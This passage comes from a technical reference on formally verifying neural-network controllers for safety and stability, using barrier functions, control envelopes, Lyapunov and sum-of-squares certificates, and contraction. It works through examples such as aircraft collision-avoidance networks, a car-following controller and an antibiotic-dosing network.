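h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − a)·h(x(k)) whenever h(x(k)) ≥ 0,

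for some a above 0 and at most 1. With a = 1 this is plain invariance. With a = 0.2 the safety margin h may shrink by at most 20% in one period.

In continuous time there is no next state, so the condition limits the rate at which h changes along the motion. If f now gives the rate of change of the state, the condition is

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α·h(x) whenever h(x) ≥ 0,

with a positive number α. At the edge of the set, where h is zero, h must not fall, so the loop cannot cross. Further inside it may fall, but more slowly the closer the state is to the edge. If h is a robot's distance from a wall and α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 10 metres per second from 10 metres away, but only at 1 metre per second from 1 metre away.

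The set where h ≥ 0 usually has curved edges, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input ranges. Li and colleagues therefore enclose the set in a box and use the tool to prove that, for every x in the box, either h(x) is negative or the condition holds. The continuous-time condition assumes that the command follows the state at every instant. As the pendulum benchmark showed, a controller that holds its command between readings creates a different loop, so it needs a separate proof.

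### Checking a network against a set of permitted actions

For many machines, engineers know which commands are safe before anyone trains a network. VerSAILLE, the approach of Teuber and colleagues, makes use of this knowledge:

1. Describe the plant and, for each state, a set of permitted actions, called a control envelope. Prove that the plant stays safe for ever under any controller that chooses only permitted actions.
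2. Derive from this proof a formula that decides whether a given command is permitted in a given state.
3. Use a network verifier to check that the network's command is permitted in every state of the invariant set.

If the network passes, the guarantee from the first step applies to it, because that proof covers any controller that chooses only permitted actions.

The first step uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for reasoning about programs that combine computed commands with continuous motion. The program KeYmaera X checks the proofs. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates the approach with a simplified car. Its position p must stay positive, and its controller sets the velocity v directly. The controller runs at least once every T seconds, possibly at irregular intervals.

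The envelope permits a velocity if p + T·v > 0. Since the velocity stays constant for at most T seconds, the position remains between p and p + T·v and is positive the whole time. The invariant is p > 0, and the property for the network is

if p > 0, then p + T·v > 0.

With T = 0.5 seconds, a car at 10 metres may choose any velocity above −20 metres per second, and a car at 1 metre may choose any velocity above −2 metres per second. This proof covers the motion between readings, unlike the calculation for the two-neuron loop.

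Realistic envelopes are harder to check because many network verifiers accept only linear conditions, while braking distance, for instance, grows with the square of speed. Teuber and colleagues' Mosaic algorithm solves this by splitting the inputs into regions, replacing curved conditions with straight-line approximations and passing the resulting questions to nnenum, the verifier from the CERN study. A counterexample may be a side effect of the approximation, so an SMT solver checks the network against the exact condition near that input. This check is feasible because a ReLU network is a single linear formula there. On the aircraft problem described next, Mosaic produced about 19,000 separate questions, whereas rewriting the conditions in the obvious way could have produced up to 39 trillion.

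### Results for vertical collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to the VerticalCAS networks, which advise pilots to climb or descend. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advice determines which one is used. The researchers took the envelope and the invariant from an earlier safety proof for the ACAS X collision avoidance system. They assumed the intruder flies level, and they covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet.

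| Previous advice | Verdict | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
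| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The long running times come from listing every region that contains a counterexample. The first counterexample for each network took between 2 and 83 minutes to find. In one published case, the network advises the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then switches to advising a descent. Six seconds after the switch, the aircraft has a near mid-air collision that other advice could have avoided.

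The two proofs have no time limit, but they leave out the output "clear of conflict" and apply only from states inside the invariant. When the intruder could also climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well. And since the system switches networks whenever its advice changes, two safe networks out of eight do not make the system safe, even against an intruder that stays level.

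### A car that passed a thousand tests

Prebet and colleagues later extended the approach to a car following another on a motorway. The other car may brake at any moment, and the following car's reaction time and braking strength may vary within limits. The invariant says that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching:

gap > L + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

where L is the length of a car, v and w are the speeds of the following and leading cars, b is the deceleration the following car can rely on, and B is the hardest the leading car can brake. Suppose that both travel at 30 metres per second, with b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The following car needs 90 metres to stop and the leading car 56.25, so the gap must exceed 33.75 metres plus a car length. If the following car's controller may take up to one second to react again, the car can cover another 30 metres before it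 starts to brake. The envelope therefore permits holding the current speed only if the gap exceeds 63.75 metres plus a car length.

KeYmaera X checked the safety proof for this case in about 15 seconds. The researchers trained the first network by reinforcement learning in a public driving simulator, and verification found 14,917 regions with counterexamples. In 1,000 simulated runs in which the leading car made an emergency stop, the car controlled by the network crashed 996 times. Leading cars rarely braked hard in the training simulator, so the network had very little training on emergency stops.

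For the second network, the researchers made emergency stops common in training. This network, with two layers of 16 neurons, never crashed in 1,000 test runs with a braking leading car. Verification still found 11,059 regions with counterexamples. Simulations based on them produced 4,852 crashes with normal traffic and 8,713 with a braking leading car. In 181 of the normal-traffic cases, even an emergency stop by the following car ended in a crash, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time step caused these emergency-stop crashes. With a finer time step they disappeared, but the network itself still crashed in almost all of these cases.

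### A complete example: dosing an antibiotic

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway et al., 2026) uses an invariant to verify a neural network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the infection. Every 12 hours, the network computes a dose from the patient's blood concentration of the drug, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU neurons.

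The plant model treats the body as a single container of volume V. If a patient swallows a dose D, the concentration after a time t is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ describes how fast the body absorbs the drug and kₑ how fast it eliminates it. The concentration rises, peaks at t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The peak is proportional to the dose, so we can write it as m·D, with a number m that depends on the patient. The concentrations from successive doses add up.

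The safety requirement is that the total never exceeds a limit C_safe. If c is the concentration when the network chooses a dose D, the one-step condition is

c + m·D ≤ C_safe.

With the illustrative values kₐ = 1 and kₑ = 0.1 per hour, V = 50 litres and a limit of 20 milligrams per litre, a dose's contribution to the concentration peaks after 2.6 hours, when each milligram adds 0.0155 milligrams per litre. The network may therefore give up to about 517 milligrams when the concentration is 12 milligrams per litre, but only about 65 when it is 19.

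The condition keeps the concentration within the limit indefinitely if doses are at least t* apart. By the time of each new dose, every earlier dose is past its peak, so its contribution can only fall. Until the following dose, the total therefore cannot exceed c + m·D, which is within the limit. The next decision then starts from a permitted concentration, and the argument repeats for any number of doses. Sirman and colleagues proved this in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The verifier Marabou checks the condition on the network for patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms. A specification language called Vehicle connects the two, so both use the same written specification.

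Rocq handles the exponentials, so Marabou only has to check a linear condition on the concentration and the dose. But Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the proof. The Rocq proof holds for any values of kₐ, kₑ and V, but Marabou checks the network only for the specific values that Vehicle inserts, so a patient with different values needs a new check. In practice, nobody knows these values exactly.

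Because of how Marabou handles inequalities, the specification requires a slightly positive dose even at the limit, where any dose would be unsafe. For the top 1% of permitted concentrations, the researchers therefore require only that the dose is below a tiny threshold, and they count such a dose as zero. The theorem's total includes only doses that the network gives, so it omits any drug already in the blood at the start, even though that drug influences the first dose. This should be easy to fix, since drug already in the blood only declines, but the theorem as published fully covers only patients who start with none.

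The study demonstrates a method that is still far from being a treatment. Its training data come from 50 simulated patients, and the researchers did not evaluate how well the network treats infections. They also assumed that patients swallow the vancomycin, but doctors treat severe vancomycin-sensitive infections by infusing the drug into a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it. An infusion would need a different formula for C and a new proof.

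### Finding the invariant

In all these examples, people found the invariant by understanding the plant, such as the braking distance of a car or the peak after a dose. One could fairly object that the one-step check only moves the difficulty to finding the invariant. The undecidability theorem from the previous section supports this objection. If an algorithm could find a checkable invariant for every safe loop, we could run it alongside a search for unsafe states to decide safety for every loop, which the theorem rules out.

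However, this work can be reused. An envelope and its invariant are properties of the plant, so engineers who retrain the network need to repeat only the network check. For plants without a known invariant, they can train a second neural network to serve as the barrier function. Training samples states and penalises the candidate h for being negative at states that should be safe, being positive at unsafe states, and breaking the condition on its rate of change.

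Samples cannot prove that the condition holds everywhere, so a verifier then checks the candidate. If it finds a counterexample, the training program adds that state to the samples and adjusts h, and the cycle repeats. This method is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). We can imitate it by hand for the two-neuron loop with candidates of the form h(x) = r² − x². For r = 6, the state x = 6 is a counterexample because the loop moves from there to 6.2. If we reduce r to 5.5, the state 5.5 is another counterexample because it moves to 5.6. With r = 4.9, the state 4.9 moves to 4.88, and the candidate passes. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls it unintuitive to pair an imprecise learner with a formal verifier, but reports that the pairing works on many different problems.

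The verifier used to be the bottleneck. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) speeds it up by computing linear bounds on both the barrier network and its gradient. The method divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and uses branch and bound, splitting each undecided piece along its longest edge.

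They verified barrier functions for six benchmarks, ranging from systems with two state variables to a cart-pole with four. Most of the barrier networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the largest had three layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. Five of the six checks took less than two and a half minutes on an old graphics card. The sixth took 36 minutes and used more than three million pieces, although its network was one of the small ones. The SMT solver dReal, which earlier work relied on, took more than 300 times as long to solve two of the problems and ran out of time on two others.

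These figures give the size of the barrier function network, not the size of controller the method can handle. Vertovec and colleagues verify control barrier functions, which require only that some available command keeps the state inside the set. For the two-neuron plant, the range from −4 to 4 meets this condition because a command of −1 is available at x = 4. A weaker controller that commands only −0.5 there would still let the state rise to 4.3. To certify a particular controller, engineers have to put its own command into the condition, which adds a second network to the problem. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2024 that comparable work on unlimited-time safety had handled at most 30 neurons, while each of their aircraft networks had 270.

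Two newer training methods aim to produce candidates that are easier to verify. Li and colleagues point out that CEGIS often needs a specially designed starting point and may still produce a network that is hard to verify. They recommend using the verifier's bounds in training, so that training improves the proven worst case over whole regions and not only at sample states. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, this gave a model five times faster to verify. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) propagates sets of states during training to remove the separate cycle of training and verification.

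### What a failed check means

A failed invariance check does not show that the loop is unsafe. In the two-neuron loop, the range from 0.5 to 4 fails because the state 0.5 moves to 0.1, which is outside the range but still safe. A better candidate set would pass the check.

Envelopes can also be stricter than a given situation requires. The first motorway network had 14,917 regions with counterexamples, but simulations based on them produced 538 crashes in normal traffic and 3,593 when the leading car braked hard. Even if every crash came from a different region, more than 70% of the regions led to none. The envelope forbids any action that could end in a crash under the worst permitted braking and reaction time, and these worst cases rarely occur together in a single simulation.

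An engineer should therefore replay counterexamples in a simulation of the whole loop, including its worst cases. A replay that ends in an unsafe state shows a real fault, and retraining on similar states may help. If no replay does, the engineer should next examine the invariant or the envelope.

### Safe controllers that achieve nothing

Invariance proves only that the loop avoids the specified harm. A network that never gives vancomycin would satisfy c + m·D ≤ C_safe but leave the infection untreated, and a car that always brakes would never hit the car in front but never reach its destination. Designers therefore use envelopes that permit as many actions as possible and rely on the network's training for comfort, speed or effective treatment, which they have to measure separately.

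A less obvious example for the two-neuron plant is the controller u = −0.2x, which passes the check for r = 4 and exactly meets the limit of −0.8 at x = 4. The closed loop is then x(k+1) = x(k), so a deviation of 3 stays at 3 for ever. Every interval around the target is invariant, but the controller never reduces a deviation. To exclude it, an engineer needs a condition that requires progress towards the target, such as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall in every period until the loop reaches its target.

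## Stability, region of attraction and margins

Besides safety, control engineers want to know whether a loop settles at its target, from which starting states, and how far the plant may differ from its model before the loop stops settling. For the cruise control in the first section, a single condition on bK determines all three. Loops with neural networks rarely have such a condition, so engineers look for a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, and then prove that it is valid.

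### What a Lyapunov function proves

A loop is asymptotically stable at its target if it meets two conditions. First, small deviations stay small, meaning that for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a loop starting within δ of the target stays within ε of it. Second, a loop that starts close enough converges to the target. The second condition alone would allow a loop that starts near the target to swing far away before converging. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the target. If it contains every state, the stability is global; otherwise it is local.

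With the target at x = 0, a Lyapunov function V on a set S satisfies

V(0) = 0,  V(x) > 0 and V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every other x in S.

The set S must also be invariant, so that V keeps decreasing. Engineers usually choose a sublevel set, which contains all states with V(x) below some level ρ, because the loop cannot leave it while V decreases. If V and the closed-loop dynamics are continuous, every bounded sublevel set on which these conditions hold is part of the region of attraction.

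For the two-neuron loop, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function. When |x| is at most 1, the next deviation is 0.2|x|. Above 1 it is 1.2|x| − 1, which is smaller than |x| exactly when |x| is below 5. So |x| falls whenever it is nonzero and below 5. At x = 5 the state stays where it is, and beyond 5 it diverges. The region of attraction is therefore the open interval from −5 to 5. For most plants, a Lyapunov function gives only part of the region.

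Li and colleagues use a stronger condition that also sets a minimum rate of convergence, V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some κ above 0. For |x| up to 4, the two-neuron loop meets it with κ = 0.05, so the deviation shrinks by at least 5% per period. This guarantees that a deviation of 4 falls below 1 within 28 periods. The loop needs only eight, because the deviation shrinks faster than 5% everywhere except at the edge of the range.

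It is easy to check the decrease and forget the other conditions. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, give a warning example, the plainly unstable loop x(k+1) = 2x(k) with

V(x) = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5.

The function V is never negative, and it falls at every step that starts between −0.5 and 0.5, except at 0. But it has a local maximum of 3.2 at the target, so it falls because the loop is moving away from the target. An optimisation program that searches only for a nonnegative, decreasing function can return this V.

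### Replacing the network by a range of slopes

We can often prove stability without analysing each neuron. The two-neuron network's command is u = −g·x, where the gain g is 1 for |x| up to 1 and 1/|x| beyond that. For |x| up to r, with r at least 1, the gain lies between 1/r and 1. This is a sector bound: the graph of the network lies between two straight lines through the origin. The closed loop is

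x(k+1) = (1.2 − g)·x(k),

and |x| shrinks exactly when g lies between 0.2 and 2.2. It therefore shrinks for every gain in the sector if 1/r is above 0.2, which means r below 5. Here the sector gives the exact region of attraction.

If x can be any number, the gain can be arbitrarily close to 0, and the sector runs from 0 to 1. That sector includes the zero function, which leaves the plant uncontrolled, so the global sector can't be used to prove stability. Engineers need to restrict the states before computing the sector.

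For computer searches, we write the sector as a quadratic constraint. Let v = −u be the correction. For |x| up to 4, v lies between x/4 and x, which is the same as

(v − x/4)(x − v) ≥ 0.

With V(x) = x², the decrease in one period is

x² − (1.2x − v)² = 2(v − x/4)(x − v) + (v − 0.05x)² + 0.0575x².

The first term on the right cannot be negative inside the sector, and the other two are squares. V therefore falls by at least 5.75% per period for every function in the sector. Such identities can be found with a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem whose unknowns form matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues. For a plant with several state variables, the program solves for a matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx falls, and for multipliers like the 2 in front of the first term. The program can also use a separate constraint for each neuron, which describes the network more tightly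 than one sector for the whole network.

Checking stability for each constant gain in the sector can replace this search when there is one state variable. With two, the check can miss instability, because a network's gain changes as the state moves. Suppose the correction arrives one period late, so that x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − g·x(k−1). This loop settles for every constant gain between 0.2 and 1. But if the gain repeats the pattern 0.25, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, readings of 0.6 and 1 are followed by 1.05, 0.31, −0.63 and −1.05, and the swings grow by 4.5% every four periods.

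Montazeri Hedesh and Siami (2024), in *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity*, recall Aizerman's conjecture that a feedback loop is stable for any fixed function in a sector if it is stable for every constant gain in that sector. Counterexamples disproved this in general, but it is true for positive systems, whose state variables stay nonnegative if they start nonnegative. For a linear plant, this reduces verification to two quick matrix checks, one at each end of the sector.

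The example is a linear plant with two state variables and a tanh network with layers of 10, 15, 15 and 1 neurons, trained to imitate a standard linear controller. The test proved global exponential stability for nonnegative states in 26 microseconds. A method based on quadratic constraints took 0.68 seconds on a smaller network.

The test is fast but restrictive. Its upper limit on the gain is the product of the absolute values of all the weights, layer by layer, and its lower limit is the negative of that number. This sector always includes zero gain, so the test can succeed only if the plant is stable without a controller, as it is in the example. It therefore cannot prove that a network stabilises an unstable plant, such as the one controlled by the two-neuron network. The test also requires a network without added constants.

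### Gain margin

The gain margin is the range of factors by which an engineer can multiply the controller's output before the loop becomes unstable. A factor below 1 might represent a motor that is weaker than expected. If s is the factor, the two-neuron loop near its target is

x(k+1) = (1.2 − s)·x(k),

which is stable for s between 0.2 and 2.2, or from −14 to +6.8 decibels. This margin is local, and the region of attraction changes with the factor:

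| Factor s | Multiplier near the target | Region of attraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | −1.25 to 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −4 to 4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −5 to 5 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −10 to 10 |
| 3 | −1.8 | none |

For every motor strength factor s within the local gain margin, the region of attraction runs from −5s to 5s. An engineer who relied on the local margin might accept a motor with a quarter of its expected strength (s = 0.25), and a deviation of 2 would then grow without limit. Correcting every deviation up to 4 requires a factor above 0.8, while the local margin requires only a factor above 0.2. A gain margin for a neural network controller should therefore be stated with the set of starting states it covers.

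For a larger network, engineers can compute the local margin from the network's slope at the target, if it has one there. To cover a larger region, they can give s to the verifier as an extra input. In the two-neuron example, |x| falls for every nonzero x between −4 and 4 and every s between 0.85 and 2.1, and the verifier would have to prove this.

### Sum-of-squares tests

A sector discards most of what engineers know about a network. Each relu neuron with input z and output y satisfies exact conditions,

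y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y(y − z) = 0,

because the last one forces y to be either 0 or z. If the plant model is also a polynomial, polynomial equations and inequalities describe the complete loop without any approximation.

A sum-of-squares program then searches for a Lyapunov function V. A polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative, as in the identity for the two-neuron loop. The program requires both V and its decrease to be a sum of squares plus terms that cannot be negative under the conditions on the neurons. V may depend on the neurons' outputs as well as on the state, so it can have kinks where the network does. If the search succeeds, the loop is stable. If it fails, the loop may still be stable, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, and the program searches only polynomials up to a chosen degree.

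*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to smooth networks. Earlier work had to enclose functions such as tanh in sectors because they satisfy no polynomial equation. The paper instead introduced two new neuron functions with a similar shape and an exact polynomial description.

The test system is a one-kilogram mass with a spring and a nonlinear damper. The controller is a two-neuron network similar to the one in this reference, but smooth. The program found a fourth-degree Lyapunov function that shows global stability for a discrete-time model with steps of 0.05 seconds. A global result is possible because the spring and damper bring the mass to rest even without a controller.

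The solver works to a tolerance of one millionth, so the published Lyapunov function contains the term 0.00000018·x₁. This term should be exactly zero, because it makes V slightly negative right beside the target. It is almost certainly a harmless rounding error, but a strict proof would require removing such terms and rechecking the conditions in exact arithmetic.

The second example is a network that imitates MPC for an unstable plant with two state variables. The second variable follows the rule

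x₂(k+1) = 1.05x₂(k) + 0.1u(k),

where u lies between −1 and 1. No controller can bring x₂ back once it reaches 2, so only local stability is possible. The network has two hidden layers of five neurons, plus two neurons that limit its output. The researchers trained it on 62,500 MPC solutions and then adjusted the output layer so that the loop stands still exactly at the target.

The search for the region of attraction began with a small region around the target, where the loop is almost linear, and alternately enlarged and reshaped it. Seven rounds produced a proof of stability and a region whose boundary is a fourth-degree curve. This region is smaller than the set of states for which the MPC problem has a solution, but it includes some states outside that set. The network therefore provably brings the system to the target from some states where the MPC controller it imitates cannot compute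 an input.

Both networks are tiny, with two and twelve neurons. Detailleur and colleagues chose the method partly because earlier work had scaled it to large networks, but they name the computation needed to solve large semidefinite programs as the obstacle to analysing larger controllers.

### From imitation error to stability

A network that imitates MPC can also inherit its stability. The argument treats the difference between the two commands as a disturbance:

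1. Design a robust MPC controller that tolerates any disturbance w of its command up to a limit W.
2. Prove that the network's command differs from the MPC command by at most W at every state in the operating range.
3. The loop with the network is then one of the disturbed loops from step 1, so the guarantee applies to it.

Detailleur and colleagues trained their network on a controller of this kind, tube MPC. Tube MPC plans a path for an undisturbed plant and adds a feedback term that keeps the real state in a narrow tube around the path. It plans with stricter limits than the real ones to leave room for this correction.

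If another network imitates the two-neuron network with an error of at most 0.1, the next deviation near the target is at most 0.2|x| + 0.1. From any start within 4.5 of the target, the loop approaches the range from −0.125 to 0.125 and stays close to it, but it may never settle at 0. The loop can converge to 0 only if the error is zero at the target. If the error is at most 0.5|x|, for example, the deviation near the target shrinks to at most 0.7|x| in every period.

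Li and colleagues generalize this calculation to loops with disturbances. If V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), and ψ(w) never exceeds κρ, then the state cannot leave the set where V is at most ρ. For V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.05 and ρ = 4, the largest permitted error is 0.2. This limit is tight, since an error of 0.2 at x = 4 leaves the state at 4.

Step 2 is an input-output property, although it compares the network with an optimisation problem. For linear plants with quadratic costs, engineers can settle it by mixed-integer programming, which combines ordinary variables with variables that can only be 0 or 1. A relu neuron whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number m becomes

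y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ m·d,  y ≤ z − l(1 − d),

where d is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The MPC solution needs similar yes-or-no variables for the limits that are active. The solver then finds the largest difference between the two commands.

This calculation is exact for ReLU networks, apart from numerical tolerances. The method is conservative only in step 1, because a loop may be stable even if its error exceeds W. The main drawback is computing time, since each neuron that can be either on or off may double the number of cases. This growth is undisputed, but Li and colleagues, who say such methods can handle only relatively shallow ReLU networks, develop a competing tool.

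Detailleur and colleagues assumed a limit W of 0.1 when they designed the MPC controller in their example, but did not prove that the network satisfies it. Their stability result does not depend on this assumption, because the sum-of-squares test analyses the trained network itself.

### Learned Lyapunov functions

Polynomials may be too rigid for a complicated loop, so researchers also train a second neural network to serve as V. They use the same cycle of training and checking as for learned barrier functions. The plant doesn't have to be polynomial either.

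*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) trains the controller and V together and checks them with the SMT solver dReal. The solver divides the range of states into boxes, computes an interval for each condition on each box, and splits any box where an interval is inconclusive. It can handle tanh and sine, which polynomial methods cannot describe exactly.

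Near the target this approach always gets stuck. V and its rate of change are both zero at the target, so the interval for any box that contains it includes zero, however small the box is. Hu and colleagues therefore excluded a small ball around the target from the solver's task. Inside the ball they used the linear approximation of the loop, which has a quadratic Lyapunov function, and estimated how strongly the loop curves away from that approximation. The two parts fit together if the ball's radius is below a threshold. The table gives both numbers in scaled units, in which each state variable runs from −1 to 1:

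| Plant | State variables | Neurons in controller and in V | Radius of the ball | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 3 | 80 each | 0.1 | 0.828 |
| Magnetic levitation | 3 | 80 each | 0.04 | 0.062 |
| Inverted pendulum, noisy data | 2 | 50 each | 0.05 | 0.212 |

dReal proved the conditions outside the ball in all three cases. The levitation controller holds an iron ball 7 millimetres from a magnet, and the analysis covers deviations of up to 1.5 millimetres. The Lorenz system is a famous example of chaos, but the analysis covers only states within one unit of the origin in each variable. Without control, the chaotic motion circles two points almost 30 units away.

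The step inside the ball is not yet rigorous. Hu and colleagues estimated the curvature as the largest value found at many sample points, and the true maximum may be higher. For the Lorenz system, it could be eight times the estimate before the argument failed, but for magnetic levitation an underestimate of a little over 50% would be enough. The samples also come only from the ball, while the argument needs the bound on a somewhat larger set, because the loop may briefly leave the ball after entering it. A verifier that computes guaranteed bounds on second derivatives could fix both problems.

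Bound propagation can take the place of the SMT solver. As with barrier functions, α,β-CROWN needs a box around the curved region. The simplest solution would be to require V to fall everywhere in a box, but this often fails even when V is a valid Lyapunov function. For the two-neuron loop on the box from −6 to 6, it fails at 5.5. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues instead have the verifier prove that every x in the box satisfies at least one of two conditions:

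- V(x) is at least ρ, or
- V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box.

With V(x) = |x|, ρ = 4 and κ = 0.05, the first condition holds at x = 5.5 and the second holds at x = 3, where the next state is 2.6. Every state in the box satisfies at least one of the two conditions, which proves that all states between −4 and 4 belong to the region of attraction.

In continuous time, V must fall at a sufficient rate wherever it lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂, and the motion must point inwards wherever the region touches the side of the box. These conditions guarantee that every trajectory starting with V below c₂ reaches the small set where V is at most c₁ and stays there, but not that the loop converges to the target itself. The tutorial's discrete-time program has a similar limitation, because it tolerates a violation of one millionth. With κ = 0.1, V still falls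 to 0.00001, which is enough for most machines.

The tutorial provides program templates for α,β-CROWN, including one for the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables. It reports no network sizes or running times for them, so engineers cannot judge from it how large a loop the tool can certify. It does make the tool easy to try, and α,β-CROWN can read programs written for dReal after one import line is changed.

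### Contraction

Lyapunov functions measure the distance to a known target. Contraction analysis checks whether every pair of trajectories converges. This is useful when the target moves, because converging trajectories end up following the same path wherever they start.

The result depends on how we measure distance. In the two-neuron loop, the states 3 and 4 move to 2.6 and 3.8, so the gap between them grows from 1 to 1.2, although both later converge to 0. If we instead measure the distance between states x and y as |1/(5 − x) − 1/(5 − y)|, which gives more weight to gaps near the edge of the region of attraction, the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.42. In general, a matrix M(x) defines the local measure of distance. A continuous-time loop contracts at rate c if

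M(x)J(x) + J(x)ᵀM(x) + Ṁ(x) + 2c·M(x)

has no positive eigenvalue at any state, where J contains the derivatives of the closed loop and Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the motion.

In *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, Davydov (2025) trained one network as the controller and another to supply M. To check infinitely many states, he divided the range into rectangles and computed an interval for each entry of the matrix in each rectangle. He then built one matrix for each rectangle from the largest values. If that matrix has no positive eigenvalue, the condition holds throughout the rectangle. The test is quick but conservative, because it combines worst cases that may occur at different states.

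The plant was an inverted pendulum whose motor could apply up to four times the maximum torque from gravity. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the network for M had two layers of 32. Davydov started with a very small range and enlarged it whenever the test succeeded. After 20,000 rounds of training, the condition held for angles up to 160 degrees from upright and speeds up to 5.33 radians per second.

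A proof of stability needs two more steps. The check used c = 0, which guarantees only that distances do not grow. A positive c would guarantee that they shrink, and the same method works for it. Davydov also did not show that the pendulum stays within the range, and the condition does not cover a trajectory that leaves it. Li and colleagues avoid the second problem by first proving that a sublevel set is invariant and then checking contraction inside it.

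### Stability is hard to decide even for one neuron

All of these methods can fail on a stable loop, and better algorithms will not entirely remove this problem. Detailleur and colleagues cite a result that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, so no known method is always fast, even for a network with one neuron.

A single neuron has only two on-off patterns, so the difficulty has to come from the plant, whose number of state variables can grow. When a verifier checks a large network on its own, the difficulty comes from the number of patterns. Engineers therefore cannot make stability easy to decide just by choosing a smaller network. This is a worst-case result, so a particular loop may still be simple, as the two-neuron example is.

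### Frequency response and phase margin

Many engineers design linear controllers by frequency response. When the input to such a controller is a sine wave, the output is a sine wave of the same frequency, scaled and shifted in time by amounts that do not depend on the input's size. A single curve over all frequencies therefore describes the controller completely.

A network has no such curve, because the ratio of its output to its input depends on the size of the input. When the input of the two-neuron network swings between −0.5 and 0.5, the output has the same size. When the input swings between −4 and 4, the network clips the output at −1 and 1. The output then contains other frequencies, and its component at the original frequency is only 0.31 times as large as the input.

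Near the target, the loop is linear, so the classical calculation of phase margin applies. The phase margin is the extra phase lag a loop can have before it becomes unstable. For the two-neuron loop, it is 53 degrees, measured for an oscillation lasting 6.8 control periods. A delay of one control period adds the same 53 degrees of lag to that oscillation, which is why the delayed loop from the section on feedback failures oscillates indefinitely. This margin holds only for deviations up to 1, where the network does not clip its output.

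Partial substitutes exist for larger deviations. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami mention work that applies the circle and Popov criteria to loops with ReLU networks. These tests combine the frequency response of a linear plant with a sector that bounds the nonlinear part. They can prove stability for every function in the sector, but they do not give the phase margin of a particular network, and they do not cover nonlinear plants, which have no frequency response. Engineers who want to know how much delay a loop tolerates can add the delayed readings to the model as extra state variables and repeat the Lyapunov proof for each delay. The result covers only the delays they test, and the extra variables make each proof larger.

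## From the verified model to the running machine

A closed-loop proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine. The proof assumes that the plant follows certain equations, that the sensors report the state in a certain way, that commands arrive on time, and that the device computes the same numbers as the network in the analysis. A real machine departs from all four assumptions to some degree. The guarantee holds for the real machine only if the proof allows for departures of that size.

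### When the plant differs from its equations

With the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), the two-neuron loop settles from every start between −5 and 5. Suppose the real coefficient is 1.3. For x above 1, the loop then follows x(k+1) = 1.3x(k) − 1, which has an equilibrium at x = 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33, so the region of attraction shrinks to between −3.33 and 3.33. A start at 4 is inside the region certified for 1.2, but the state now diverges, moving to 4.2, 4.46 and then 4.80. An 8% error in one coefficient thus removes a third of the region. Tests near the target would not reveal this, because small deviations still shrink to 0.3 of their size in every period.

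The remedy is to prove the property for a range of plants. If the coefficient a can be anything from 1.1 to 1.3, the interval from −r to r must pass the invariance check for every x in the interval and every a in the range. The worst case is a = 1.3, which limits r to 3.33. If a disturbance can also shift x by up to 0.1 in each period, the limit falls to 3. A verifier can treat a and the disturbance as extra inputs with their own ranges. Because the check covers one period at a time, the result also holds if a drifts within its range during operation.

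This robustness shrinks the certified interval, which ends at 3 instead of 5 even if the real coefficient is exactly 1.2. Each uncertain coefficient also adds a dimension for the verifier to split, and the product a·x is nonlinear, although the plant is linear for any fixed a. If a reachability tool lets a take a new value in every period, its analysis includes behaviour that a constant coefficient cannot produce. Treating a as an extra state variable avoids this but makes the problem larger.

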